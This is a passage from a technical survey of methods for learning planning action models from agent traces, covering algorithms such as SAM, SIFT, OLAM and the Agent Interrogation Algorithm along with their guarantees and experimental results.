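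The proof splits ε in half, allowing ε/2 for rare actions and ε/2 for superfluous preconditions. An action that occurs in fewer than ε/(2|A|) of the traces may never appear in the log, but at most ε/2 of the tasks need any such action. There are at most d^(|X|·|A|) ways to assign preconditions, and any assignment that would block more than ε/2 of the tasks has a probability of at most (1 − ε/2)^m of being consistent with all m traces. When m is at least the value given by the formula, these probabilities add up to less than δ/2 over all such assignments.

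Stern and Juba's example has one truck, one package and three locations, which gives two variables and twelve actions. With ε and δ both set to 5 per cent, the formula gives about 7,300 traces. Many of these are needed only because the learner treats driving from A to B and driving from B to C as unrelated actions. For the same reason, a model learned with eight blocks doesn't cover actions that involve a ninth.

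Juba and colleagues removed the waste by learning parameterised actions directly, in the version that researchers now call SAM (safe action model learning). Their bound is

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2 ln 3 · N + ln(1/δ))

where N is the number of pairs of a lifted predicate and an action. It doesn't depend on the number of objects. For a similar truck problem it asks for 324 traces at the same 5 per cent levels, and for Blocksworld, which has 32 pairs, it works out at 1,467.

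In experiments, SAM needed far less data than the bounds. Juba and colleagues ran it on twelve benchmark domains, feeding in transitions one by one until the learned model was equivalent to the true one. One trace was enough in eleven domains, and Parking took two. In Blocksworld with seven blocks, SAM needed 13 transitions, while FAMA, a learner built for incomplete recordings, needed 22. On the largest Floortile problem, SAM needed 16 and FAMA 52. The bounds are much higher partly because they have to hold for any distribution of tasks. The experimenters also knew the true model, so they could stop when SAM had learned it. An assessor who didn't know the true model couldn't tell that the same 13 transitions were enough.

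Both bounds assume that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. This assumption is needed for completeness but not for safety, so if a user gives a delivery robot an entirely new kind of errand, the model may yield no plan for it. If a planner with limited time produced the traces, the bound covers only the tasks that this planner could have solved.

### Beyond plain preconditions and effects

*Passive Algorithms*, a page in the documentation for the benchmark software AMLGym, lists SAM as the algorithm for full observability without noise. Most work since 2021 has gone into widening the class of agents SAM can handle.

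The original algorithm is limited by its assumption that an action's parameters always stand for different objects. If an action A(x, y) is recorded only with the same object o in both places, and L(o) becomes true, the effect could be L(x), L(y) or both. Juba and colleagues' extended version keeps these alternatives as a logical formula, and allows the action only where its result is certain. A later transition can resolve the ambiguity. For example, if A(o1, o2) runs when L(o1) is already true, and L(o2) is false afterwards, L(y) can't be an effect, so L(x) must be. However, the model may need exponentially many substitute actions to express the remaining uncertainty.

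A learner can handle preconditions containing "or" by treating each small group of alternatives as a possible precondition, but this needs many more traces. Juba and colleagues proposed a similar approach for effects that occur only under some condition. If the condition has at most k literals, the learner can keep track of all conditions of that size. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* developed this approach into Conditional-SAM, an algorithm that learns parameterised models and keeps the safety guarantee. Jewett and colleagues use a simpler method, which they call Cluster&Intersect, as a baseline. It groups an action's transitions by what changed and learns a separate branch for each group.

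Numeric conditions are harder to learn. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) presents N-SAM, which keeps the usual rules for predicates but allows an action only when the numeric values lie within the convex hull of the recorded successes. This is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Suppose the rover has sampled rocks at 60, 75 and 90 per cent charge. N-SAM then allows sampling between 60 and 90 per cent. It forbids sampling even at 95 per cent, because the data don't rule out an upper limit. To learn an action, N-SAM needs at least one more independent observation than the action has relevant numeric variables. An improved version, N-SAM*, can start from a single observation.

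*Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) describes ROSAME, which trains a neural network for each action to assign probabilities to the possible roles of each predicate rather than eliminating candidates. It uses four roles instead of seven values. The probabilities make it usable with noisy input, but they can't support a proof like Stern and Juba's.

### What successful runs leave out

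The condition that x must be red is a spurious precondition. SAM produces such preconditions whenever the log lacks variety. *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (2022) gives an extreme example, using a variant of SAM for uncertain outcomes. A robot that fetches coffee leaves the office without an umbrella in three of four traces, always from the same starting state. The learned preconditions for leaving are a copy of that state: the robot is in the office, it has no umbrella, it is dry, it has no coffee, and the user has no coffee. Under this model, a robot that already has coffee can't leave without an umbrella.

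Juba and colleagues prove that no model that is provably safe on the same traces allows more than SAM's does, so a better algorithm wouldn't help without more evidence. A log of successful runs contains no case of the agent being unable to do something, and as Nayyar and colleagues point out, an agent may never visit the states in which an action would fail.

Spurious preconditions do a planner little harm if the traces are varied enough. Many are always true in practice, like the non-empty hand, and rule out nothing. The others were true in every recorded run, so they will mostly be true in similar tasks, and the bound on ε makes this precise. When one does rule out a needed action, the planner misses a plan that would have worked, but the plans it does find still work. The traces weren't varied enough in TPP, the domain where Stern and colleagues found that SAM's model solved no problems.

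For someone judging an agent's limits, the reply is much weaker. Such a person wants to know what it means when the model finds no plan. Stern and Juba work this out with Bayes' rule. If μ is the share of tasks that the agent can really do, then

Pr(the agent can do it | no plan found) = εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ)

If ε is 5 per cent and 90 per cent of tasks are feasible, 31 per cent of the model's negative verdicts would be wrong. With the same ε and 99 per cent of tasks feasible, 83 per cent would be wrong. Reducing the 31 per cent to 5 per cent would require an ε of about 0.6 per cent and more than eight times as many traces.

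A more serious problem is that the safety theorem covers only plans that a user makes with the learned model and has the agent carry out. Many agents do their own planning, using everything they can actually do. A model with too many preconditions is risky for predicting what such an agent might do by itself, because it leaves out some of the agent's abilities. If a user reads that the arm can stack only red blocks and so leaves a fragile white one within reach, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the arm will leave it alone.

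The cautious choice there is the most permissive model that fits the evidence. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* presents an algorithm, VSLAM, that keeps track of both this model and the most restrictive one. If the restrictive model yields a plan, the agent can do the task. If even the permissive model yields none, the agent can't do it with the listed actions. If only the permissive model yields a plan, it is not yet known whether the agent can do the task. A report for users could present the red blocks as an unknown of this kind rather than as a fact about the arm.

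With successful runs alone, however, the permissive model has no preconditions and rules out very little. It gains them only from failed attempts. Suppose the arm is holding b3, which isn't red, b2 is clear, and an attempt to stack b3 on b2 fails. Of the eleven remaining candidate preconditions, only "x is red" was false, so it must be a real precondition. A failure is less informative when several candidates are false. If the arm is empty and b1 is on the table, a failed attempt to stack b1 violates four of the eleven, and the learner knows only that at least one of those four is real.

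The VSLAM experiments used four domains, with extra parameters added to the actions to make learning harder. The Blocksworld data contained 66 distinct successes and 882 failures, which came from attempting random actions in the states the plans passed through. The permissive model generally predicted better at first, but the cautious one overtook it as examples accumulated. Working agents seldom try hundreds of impossible actions, so an ordinary log will contain few such failures, and an assessor who wants them usually has to cause them deliberately.

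Learning from failed actions doesn't let the cautious model permit an action in any more states. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for numeric preconditions that are conjunctions of linear inequalities. If the rover fails to sample at 40 per cent charge, the safe range is still 60 to 90 per cent, because the true threshold could be anywhere between 40 and 60. A permissive model can use the failure to set a provisional limit between 40 and 60. The paper's system, NOAM, plans with the cautious model first, then with the permissive one, and explores if both fail. In nine numeric domains, it learned models that solved most test problems after fewer than 100 episodes.

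Successful runs can supply some evidence of preconditions if the assessor assumes that the agent takes no unnecessary actions. *Learning Planning Domains from Non-Redundant Fully-Observed Traces* (Bachor and Behnke, 2024) studies traces from which no action can be removed without making the plan fail, and analyses how this affects how hard it is to compute a model. Suppose a rover's only goal is to get a rock sample, and it recharges before sampling the rock. If the plan would have failed without recharging, sampling must require something that recharging brought about. But if the rover recharges every morning out of routine, the same reasoning leads the assessor to infer a precondition that doesn't exist.

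## Learning when the recording leaves out states or actions

With complete recordings, a learner can work out each predicate's role in each action separately by ruling out possibilities. Suppose a Blocksworld log omits the states and lists only the actions, unstack b1 from b2 and then stack b1 on b3. Whether the arm was holding b1 in between depends on the effects of unstack, so the learner can't determine the precondition of stack without a hypothesis about those effects. It therefore has to judge candidate descriptions of different actions together.

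Aineto, Jiménez Celorrio and Onaindia (2019), in *Learning action models with minimal observability*, classify recordings by what is missing. If a log shows every state and every action, they consider learning a STRIPS model straightforward. If some state information is missing but the log shows how many steps the agent took, a learner can translate the task into a satisfiability problem, a list of logical constraints on yes-or-no variables, which general-purpose solvers can handle. If actions are missing too, any number of them may have happened between two observations, so the translation no longer works directly.

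### Four earlier systems

ARMS (2005) uses weighted MAX-SAT, a variant of satisfiability. The variables stand for claims such as "clear(y) is a precondition of stack". Some constraints come from the general rules of STRIPS, some from actions that frequently occur together in the example plans, and some from any states in the log. Each constraint has a weight, and the solver looks for the model that maximises the total weight of the satisfied constraints. ARMS can learn from very sparse logs, but Aineto and colleagues point out that the resulting model is not guaranteed to explain all the observed plans.

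SLAF (simultaneous learning and filtering), by contrast, is exact. It maintains one logical formula that covers every combination of current state and action model consistent with the log so far, and updates it after each step. The tests used sequences of 1,000 random actions with ten statements visible at a time. The tested version learned effects, but the preconditions it learned were often inaccurate because it assumed that every action in the log had succeeded.

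LOCM needs neither states nor predicates. Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013), in *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*, assume that objects of the same kind behave alike and that each moves through a fixed set of states. LOCM builds one state machine for each kind of object. In their example about changing a tyre, part of the log is open(c1), fetch_jack(j1, c1), fetch_wrench(wr1, c1), close(c1). No action involves container c1 between open and fetch_jack, so open must leave it in the state from which fetch_jack starts. Using a few more lines of the log, LOCM reduces eight provisional states to two, which a person would recognise as "open" and "closed".

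LOCM then looks for relations between objects. If a wrench always comes out of the container it was last put in, LOCM adds a slot for a container to the wrench's "stored" state. More data can refute such a guess but never confirm it. LOCM produced a usable model of the card game FreeCell from logs of a person playing it.

LOCM's assumptions can also make it miss conditions in very small domains. If an action needs two conditions, each produced by a different action, and uses both up, LOCM finds only one of them, because one is enough to explain why the action can't run twice in a row. A user would then read that the action is possible even when the other condition is missing.

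FAMA, a system by Aineto and colleagues, turns learning into a planning problem. The planner is given artificial actions for writing a model, such as "insert holding(x) as a precondition of stack", and others for applying the model and checking the result against the log. A solution first writes a model, then uses it to get from the first recorded state to the last, passing through everything recorded in between. In one example, block B starts on top of block A and ends up under it. The log contains only the first and last states and two actions, putdown(B) and stack(A, B). The planner has to supply the missing unstack and pickup actions, as well as the descriptions of all four actions.

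FAMA can work even from the first and last states alone, provided that the observations contain no errors. It then returns one model that fits, but many others may fit equally well. For example, if the log contains no action names, nothing connects the name pickup to a particular behaviour, so a model with the descriptions of pickup and putdown swapped fits the log just as well.

### A model from action sequences alone

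*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) introduces SIFT, an algorithm that uses the same bare logs as LOCM but is proven to learn a correct model from enough of them. SIFT assumes that no action makes a statement true when it is already true, or false when it is already false. So if two actions affect the same statement and no action between them does, one must make it true and the other false.

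Take a delivery robot with this log:

pick(o1, c), move(c, c′), drop(o1, c′), pick(o1, c′)

SIFT might hypothesise that only pick and drop change some one-slot predicate, which applies to the object in their first position. The relevant actions for o1 are then pick, drop, pick. If pick makes the predicate true and drop makes it false, the sequence is consistent, so the hypothesis survives. Another hypothesis is that only pick changes the predicate. The relevant actions are then pick, pick, so SIFT discards this hypothesis because the same action would have to make the predicate true once and false the next time.

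The algorithm runs this test for every combination of actions and argument positions that could define a predicate. Each test checks whether a set of items can be coloured with two colours so that certain pairs differ and others match, which takes little time. There could be too many combinations to test, so SIFT reduces the number by inferring from the log which objects belong to the same type. In Gripper, this and a fixed ordering of the types reduce the number of candidate two-slot predicates from 16,383 to 12.

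SIFT takes the model's predicates and effects from the surviving hypotheses, which it also uses to reconstruct the truth values along each trace. It then finds the preconditions by SAM's cautious rule.

The predicates SIFT learns have no names, which is a drawback for users. Someone has to work out that the predicate in the example means "held", and because SIFT chooses signs arbitrarily, it could equally have come out as "not held". SIFT also finds correct but redundant predicates. For the sliding-tile puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into the one blank space on a board, it returned 26 predicates, whereas the original model had two that change. An assessor who wanted a model in the user's vocabulary would still have to translate these predicates.

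Gösgens and colleagues prove that some finite set of traces is always enough for SIFT to learn a model equivalent to the true one. The proof uses "extended" traces, which also record when two points in the logs are the same state. There is no simple way to check whether a given set of traces is enough, and they suspect the question may be undecidable in general.

The researchers tested SIFT on 14 benchmark domains with five random traces each. In 12 of them, plain traces of 25 to 800 actions produced models that passed every test on larger problems. The trace lengths were chosen to achieve this, so the result shows how little data can be enough, but not how often an arbitrary log would be enough. With one trace instead of five, the success rate in the delivery domain was 36 per cent.

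In the other two domains, Grid and Sokoban, plain traces of 10,000 actions gave success rates of 0 and 4 per cent. Random walks there run into dead ends and stop producing new information. In Grid, the robot also opens each locked cell only once, from one side, so a plain trace never shows that opening it from another side leads to the same state. SIFT learned both domains after an action for locking cells again was added to Grid and one for pulling boxes was added to Sokoban. Irreversible actions are therefore difficult for this method, and a user has more reason to ask about them than about any others.

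### What the arguments give away

SIFT's logs contain more information about states than they seem to. In STRIPS, an action can change a statement only if all the objects in that statement are among the action's arguments. Lifting b1 off b2 makes b2 clear, so the log entry has to be unstack(b1, b2), which shows that b1 was on b2. In the sliding-tile puzzle, each entry has to name the tile, the cell it leaves and the cell it enters, whereas a natural log would just contain "up". Whoever writes the log must therefore know which objects the model will need, which is already a good deal of the model.

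*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* introduces a language called STRIPS+, in which an action can leave out an argument if its precondition identifies the object uniquely. The precondition of up, with no arguments at all, is

blank(z₁) ∧ above(z₁, z₂) ∧ at(z₃, z₂)

Here z₁ is the blank cell, z₂ the cell above it and z₃ the tile in that cell. Wherever the move is possible, each variable has exactly one value, so the log doesn't need to include it.

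The paper's algorithm, SYNTH, finds such descriptions by adding one condition at a time. It keeps a condition only if some object satisfies it in every recorded state where the action ran, and stops when exactly one object does. This recovers even objects that don't appear in the action's effects. Suppose an action moves a package between two trucks that must be at the same location. The location isn't in the effects, so a learner that uses only the effects would miss this requirement. SYNTH can identify the location as the place where the first truck is.

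Small worlds can mislead the method. If a robot has only worked in two rooms, "the room where the robot isn't" identifies a single room, but it would not in a building with three. In one version of the sliding-tile puzzle, SYNTH needed recordings from a 5×5 board because smaller boards produced descriptions that were not valid in general.

### Three degrees of seeing the state

SYNTH requires observed states, and SIFT requires all the action arguments. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) runs the two in a loop, so that each supplies the input the other is missing. For example, suppose that in Blocksworld the trace records only the lifted block for unstack and pickup, only the block underneath for stack, and no arguments for putdown.

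1. The learner finds a predicate that unstack and pickup make true of the block they name, and that stack and putdown make false of whichever block it currently applies to. It never applies to two blocks at once. This is holding.
2. The block that stack puts down must be the one the arm is holding, so the learner can fill in that argument.
3. With both arguments of stack known, it finds a two-slot predicate that stack makes true and unstack makes false. This is on.
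4. The predicate on then identifies the block underneath the one that unstack lifts.

The paper distinguishes three cases by how much of the state the learner observes. In all three, the log contains every action, though some of the actions' arguments may be missing.

- The learner sees no part of the state. The delivery robot's log must then give the cell it moves to and the package it picks up, but not where it came from or what it drops.
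- The learner fully observes some predicates, meaning that it sees every true instance of them. If these include the robot's position and the layout of the grid, the log can replace the destination with "right" or "up".
- The learner observes some predicates only locally. It sees just the instances that involve an object which a currently possible action would use. If the robot can see which package is in its own cell, and no cell holds more than one, then even pick needs no argument.

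For the sliding-tile puzzle, a log of moves without their arguments is enough if the learner always sees where the blank is and observes the tiles' positions locally. On a 4×4 board, it sees at most four of the fifteen tiles at a time. It must see the blank because the precondition starts there and everything else follows from the blank's position. The four moves have twelve arguments in STRIPS. The log had to include eight of them when the learner saw none of the board, whereas SYNTH needed none when given full states.

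The proof that these algorithms can learn an equivalent model requires three main conditions. Effects must always change something, and the agent must be able to return to its starting state from anywhere. The dependencies must also not be circular, so if the learner needs a predicate to recover an argument, it must be able to learn that predicate without the argument. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the algorithms also learned some domains where the agent cannot return to its starting state.

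"Equivalent" here means that the two models accept and reject the same sequences of actions. A model rejects a sequence only if one action makes a precondition of a later action false and no action in between restores it. The comparison excludes facts that never change, such as which cells are adjacent. Without a new building's layout, a user therefore can't determine from an equivalent model whether the robot could get through the building.

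In experiments, the version given no states learned correct models in all 14 domains from logs that contained 55 per cent of the arguments on average. The version given partly visible states also learned correct models in all three domains tested. However, the researchers had removed only arguments that the algorithms could recover, and they used extended traces. An assessor can produce such traces by resetting a simulator to the same state, but a log of ordinary work will rarely show that two states are identical. Computing time can also be a problem. Thirteen of the 14 domains took under three minutes each, but Driverlog took about 31 hours.

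### Learning by predicting the next action

Language models learn by predicting the next word. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) ask whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, learns something a planner can use when it is trained on actions instead of words. Their networks predict at each point in a sequence whether the next action is possible.

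One design, the STRIPS Transformer, has a separate component for each statement, which finds the most recent action that changed it. The other is an ordinary transformer with "stick-breaking" attention, which favours the most recent relevant step and doesn't need position numbers. For most problems, the training set had 100,000 sequences of up to 50 actions, with equal numbers of possible and impossible actions, and the test sequences had up to 200 actions. A sequence counted as correct only if the network classified every action in it correctly.

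On the larger problems in five domains, the stick-breaking network got 96 to 100 per cent of the test sequences right. Two standard transformers scored over 99 per cent in training but only 24 to 58 per cent on the longer test sequences. Accuracy on recordings like the training data was therefore a poor guide to performance on longer tasks.

To extract a readable model, the researchers added artificial actions that made the statements true at the start and tested which were true at the end. After training, they could insert a test action after any step and reconstruct the state from the network's predictions. They counted a statement as a precondition if it was true in at least 95 per cent of an action's uses. With the model extracted from the stick-breaking network, a planner solved every test problem in four domains and 98 per cent in the fifth, a maze.

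Models extracted from the standard transformers did just as well when the researchers used short sequences for the extraction, but with long sequences they solved at most 32 per cent of the problems. A STRIPS model describes single steps, so a network that starts making errors after 100 actions can still yield a correct model. The STRIPS Transformer was less reliable despite its built-in structure, and with varied starting states it solved no problems in the larger maze.

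This approach needs much more data than SIFT, including failed actions. The networks also learn a separate description for each combination of objects, such as stacking A on B, although replacing the objects with variables afterwards gave a general model in the example shown. SIFT, however, couldn't learn the eight-block problem's 128 actions separately, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of action types.

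### Learning from images

In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) use recordings that each contain images, the actions with all their arguments, and a complete symbolic description of the final state. The learner has to interpret the images and find the action model at the same time.

An earlier system, ROSAME-I, interprets each image separately and then compares neighbouring interpretations with the action model. If the robot's gripper is outside the picture, the interpretation is a guess, and its errors carry over into the action model. The new system, NeSyAM, interprets the first image and then samples whole sequences of states that obey the STRIPS rules. It adjusts the action model until these sequences fit the visible parts of the images and the final state.

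The researchers compared the systems in six domains with the images fully visible, with random regions masked, and with the regions relevant to the current action masked. In 90 of the 191 predicate-action pairs, the predicate was a precondition or effect of the action, and in the other 101 it was neither. The table gives the number of pairs each system classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

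| Images | Real roles found, of 90 (NeSyAM / ROSAME-I) | Uninvolved predicates recognised, of 101 (NeSyAM / ROSAME-I) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 90.0 / 87.0 | 28.3 / 96.3 |
| Random regions masked | 88.3 / 61.3 | 36.3 / 46.3 |
| Action regions masked | 89.3 / 68.0 | 24.3 / 59.0 |

NeSyAM finds nearly everything that matters even when parts of the images are missing, but it also gives a role to most of the predicates that should have none. Kikaj and colleagues attribute these extra roles mainly to the same ambiguity that left "x must be red" in SAM's model of stack. ROSAME-I resolves the ambiguity with a built-in preference, whereas NeSyAM relies only on the recordings. The masks never covered the first image or the final description, so the experiment doesn't show how well either system would work without them.

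### What each kind of recording can support

| What the recording contains | What a learner can recover | How closely it matches the true model |
|---|---|---|
| First and last states, perhaps some actions (FAMA) | One model that explains the recording | Other models may fit equally well |
| All actions with all arguments, no states (SIFT) | Unnamed predicates, preconditions and effects | Accepts the same action sequences, given enough traces |
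| All actions with some arguments, and no states or some predicates (the 2026 extensions of SIFT) | The same, plus the missing arguments | Accepts the same action sequences, if the dependencies aren't circular |
| Possible and impossible actions, with start and end states (transformers) | A description of each action on particular objects | Close in tests, with no guarantee |
| Images, all actions and the final state (NeSyAM) | Nearly all real preconditions and effects | Many spurious entries remain |

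All these methods assume that one fixed model produced every trace. Suppose that after an update, the delivery robot puts a package down whenever it scans it. From the old logs alone, SIFT can learn a correct predicate for "held" that only pick and drop change. From the new logs alone, it can learn a correct one that pick, drop and scan all change. If the logs are combined, SIFT would discard both predicates, because the old one fails where the robot picks up the same package twice without a drop in between, and the new one fails where the robot scans a package and then drops it.

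## Learning a model by questioning the agent

An assessor with a simulator can find out with one test whether the robot arm in Blocksworld can stack only red blocks, which a log of successful runs could not show. The assessor takes a state from which the arm has already stacked a red block, swaps that block for a blue one and repeats the action. If the arm now fails, the colour is a precondition, because nothing else has changed. If it succeeds, the colour is not required, and the final state also shows whether the arm has painted the block red.

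Choosing one's own tests in this way is called active learning. Ordinary logs contain few failures, and a failure usually has several possible explanations. An assessor who picks the starting state can set up a test so that a failure has only one possible explanation.

Suppose n properties of the state might matter to an action, and the assessor can set each one independently. Given one state in which the action works, the assessor can find the precondition with n more tests by changing one property at a time. Each change that makes the action fail reveals a condition. Finding that first working state can be much harder. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proves that identifying a conjunction of conditions on n properties can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. With ten properties that all matter, the action works in only one of 1,024 combinations, and each failed test rules out only the combination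 tried. The assessor may therefore need 1,023 tests, compared with ten when a working state is already known. Most actions have fewer conditions (with three, a random combination works one time in eight), but every method in this section still needs a way to get its first successes.

### Experiments, automata and exploration

Gil's EXPO, which repaired a planner's operators in the 1990s, searched for a missing precondition using successes from its own history. It first tested the predicates that those successes had in common. If none of them was the missing precondition, EXPO tested the differences between one past success and the failed state, and if that didn't help either, it asked the user. EXPO experimented only after something had gone wrong. *GLIB* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) points out that nothing directs such a method towards parts of the world it has not visited. The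 GLIB system sets itself goals it has never seen achieved and plans for them with its current model. A plan that fails is useful because it exposes an error in the model. The harmful errors are those that make a reachable goal look impossible, so GLIB takes a random action when it finds no plan.

Computer scientists had a precise theory of learning by questions before EXPO. Angluin's algorithm L* learns a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that accepts some sequences of symbols and rejects others. If the symbols are an agent's actions and the accepted sequences are those it can execute, the automaton describes the agent. L* sends two types of query to a teacher. A membership query checks whether a particular sequence is accepted, and an equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a sequence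 that it wrongly accepts or rejects.

University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, works through an automaton that accepts a sequence of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The learner first finds that it rejects the empty sequence, "a" and "b", and proposes a one-state machine that rejects everything. The teacher answers with "bbb". L* uses this to find a second state, proposes another machine that rejects everything, and gets "bbb" again. Its third proposal has four states and is correct. In general, for an automaton with m states and an alphabet of size |Σ|, L* needs at most m equivalence queries and about

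m²(1 + |Σ|) + m log n

membership queries, where n is the length of the longest counterexample.

A black-box agent in a simulator can answer membership queries by trying the sequence. It can't answer equivalence queries, and without them the learner in the example would have had no reason to replace its first machine. Angluin instead tests the proposed model on random cases. A model that is wrong on more than 1 per cent of cases has a less than 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tests. The learned model is therefore probably approximately correct for cases drawn in the same way as the tests.

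L* also needs a separate state for every situation the agent can be in. Blocksworld with eight blocks has 695,417 such situations, but its symbolic model has only four action descriptions, however many blocks there are. Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues present OLAM, an algorithm that learns such descriptions by exploring, in *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning*. Like SAM, OLAM starts with every predicate as a possible precondition. It then plans a route to a state where trying some action would be informative. In some such states, an untested group of possible preconditions is false. If the action works there, OLAM removes the whole group; if it fails, OLAM records that at least one member of the group is a real precondition. In others, the action is certain to work, and a possible effect would be visible if it were real. OLAM stops when it can reach no informative state.

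At that point OLAM's model allows exactly the plans that would work from the state where exploration ended, with the objects present there. If a planner that searches exhaustively finds no plan, the task is impossible from that state. Finding no plan with SAM's cautious model wouldn't show this. But OLAM's guarantee does not extend to other starting points. For example, a robot that has explored its way into a dead end may correctly conclude that it can't get out, but it can't infer much from that about what it could do elsewhere.

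Lamanna and colleagues tested OLAM on 23 benchmark domains, and in 14 of them one small problem provided enough experience. Every learned model included all the real preconditions, and five were identical to the true model. The others had extra preconditions about facts that no action can change and that held in every state OLAM could reach. Effects were missing only in Rover, where some actions both add and delete the same statement, which the algorithm assumes no action does. Precision averaged 0.92 and recall 0.99, compared with 0.45 and 0.63 for random exploration. However, the paper's text and results table differ on which figure in each pair is precision and which is recall.

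### The Agent Interrogation Algorithm

OLAM explores an environment for the agent's own benefit, whereas the Agent Interrogation Algorithm (AIA) questions somebody else's agent on behalf of a user. Verma and colleagues introduced AIA in *Asking the Right Questions*. In *Sample Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, Verma explains that the questioning is automated because most non-experts don't know which questions would reveal an AI system's limits.

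AIA uses one type of question, the plan-outcome query, which consists of a start state and a plan. For example, the start state could have truck t1 and package p1 at location l1, and the plan could be to load the package, drive to l2 and unload it. The answer gives the number of steps the agent completed and the state it ended in. To answer, the agent only has to run the plan in a simulator.

The algorithm works with *abstract models*, in which some pal-tuples are undecided, meaning they have no mode yet. If the effect of loading on at(?p, ?l) has the mode "absent", the model predicts that loading leaves the package where it was, whereas if the effect is undecided, the model doesn't predict whether the package moves.

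Verma and colleagues arrange the abstract models in a lattice. At the top is the empty model, with nothing decided. Each step down decides one more pal-tuple, and the models at the bottom are complete. Rejecting an abstract model also rejects everything below it that shares its decisions: three models one level down, nine at the next level, and so on. AIA never builds the whole lattice, which would be far too large. It follows one path from top to bottom, and at each level does the following:

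1. It picks an undecided pal-tuple and makes three variants of each surviving model, with the mode positive, negative and absent.
2. For each pair of variants, it looks for a start state and a plan about which the two make different predictions.
3. It puts this query to the agent and discards a variant whose prediction was wrong.
4. If the agent couldn't complete the plan, AIA investigates the action that failed.

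The search for a query is itself a planning problem, so an ordinary planner can solve it. Call the two variants i and j. AIA gives each its own copy of the start state and lets both carry out the same plan. An action is available if at least one variant allows it:

pre(a) = preᵢ(a) ∨ preⱼ(a)

If both variants allow the action, each changes its own copy according to its effects. If only one variant allows it, a dummy statement p_ψ becomes true. The planner's goal is to make the two copies differ in some statement or to make p_ψ true. Any plan that achieves this goal is a question for which the two variants predict different outcomes.

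Because the variants differ in only one pal-tuple, they give the same result until the plan reaches that tuple's action, so that action always comes last. A second dummy predicate stops the planner from basing its question on actions whose relation to the tested predicate is still unknown. This means AIA can't begin with an effect, because it has no action it can count on being able to execute until it has learned something about preconditions.

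### One refinement of load_truck

The delivery agent in *Asking the Right Questions* has an action load_truck(?p, ?t, ?l), which puts package ?p into truck ?t at location ?l. The action actually requires both the truck and the package to be at ?l, and it makes in(?p, ?t) true and at(?p, ?l) false. Suppose AIA has so far established only that the truck must be at ?l, and must next determine the action's effect on in(?p, ?t).

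It makes the three variants and compares positive with absent. These two predict different outcomes as soon as the agent loads anything, so a plan with one step, load_truck(p1, t1, l1), is enough. The planner needs a start state in which the truck is at l1, but the package can be anywhere because no variant specifies its location. Suppose the planner picks a state in which p1 is at l2.

The agent reports that it completed zero steps. AIA rejects neither variant, since the failure may be unrelated to the effect it is testing. AIA discards a variant only when the variant is wrong about a plan that the agent completed.

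AIA then searches its stock of sampled states for one in which the truck is at l1 and loading works. It finds a state with p1 also at l1. Any statement that is false in this state can't be a positive precondition, so the package does not have to be in the truck already. Next, AIA tests which of the statements that are true only in the successful state are required for loading. If it moves the package away again, loading fails, so at(?p, ?l) is a positive precondition. It tests for negative preconditions in the same way, by making false statements true.

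Once AIA knows the precondition, it can repeat its original question from the successful state. The agent completes the step and p1 is now in the truck, as the positive variant predicted. The absent and negative variants predicted that in(p1, t1) would be false, so AIA discards both, along with every complete model containing either. The agent's answer also shows that p1 is no longer at l1, which AIA will use later to determine the effect on at(?p, ?l).

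*Asking the Right Questions* describes how AIA investigates the failed action in a way that can't be quite right. As described, AIA adds facts to the state in which the action failed, and records each as a negative precondition if the action still fails and as absent from the precondition if it works. Adding at(p1, l1) makes loading work, so AIA would record the one missing condition as irrelevant. This is probably a slip in the text, since the experiments recovered correct models. Anyone reimplementing AIA should start from the state in which the action succeeded.

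### What the theorems need

Verma and colleagues prove three theorems about AIA. First, the planning problem has a solution exactly when some plan-outcome query separates the two variants. Second, if the agent completes the plan and a variant predicted a failure or a different result, that variant can't be part of the agent's true model, so AIA can safely discard it. They combine these results to prove the third theorem, the main guarantee that AIA always terminates and returns a set of models that are all functionally equivalent to the agent's.

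Discarding variants is safe only if the agent is *expressible*, meaning that some combination of modes describes it correctly. Suppose a truck can load a package only if it has room, and otherwise the package falls on the ground. If AIA queries the agent about loading an empty truck, it rejects every variant except "positive" for in(?p, ?t) and never tests the others again. The user gets a complete but incorrect model, with no sign of the error.

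Jewett and colleagues tested OLAM, an active learner that also assumes plain STRIPS actions, in six domains with conditional effects, allowing it 100 actions in each. Its models solved none of the test tasks in five domains and an average of 20 per cent in Satellite. Their own learner, OHCAM, starts with simple effects and adds conditions when the evidence shows they are needed. Its models solved at least 96 per cent of the tasks in five domains and 70 per cent in the sixth.

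When a candidate makes a wrong prediction, OHCAM lowers its probability, whereas AIA eliminates it, so one misread sensor does less damage in OHCAM.

AIA's guarantee also requires a faithful simulator. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that errors in programming or simulator design would carry over into the model, and suggest formally verifying simulators to address this. Verification could show that a simulator meets its specification, but would not by itself show that the specification matches the agent's working environment.

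The least visible requirement is that, when the agent can't complete a query, AIA must find a sampled state where the failed action works. That state must also contain everything that the two variants predicted would be true just before the failure. According to the termination proof, AIA must finish because it settles at least one of finitely many pal-tuples in every round. The proof doesn't cover the case where the sample has no suitable state.

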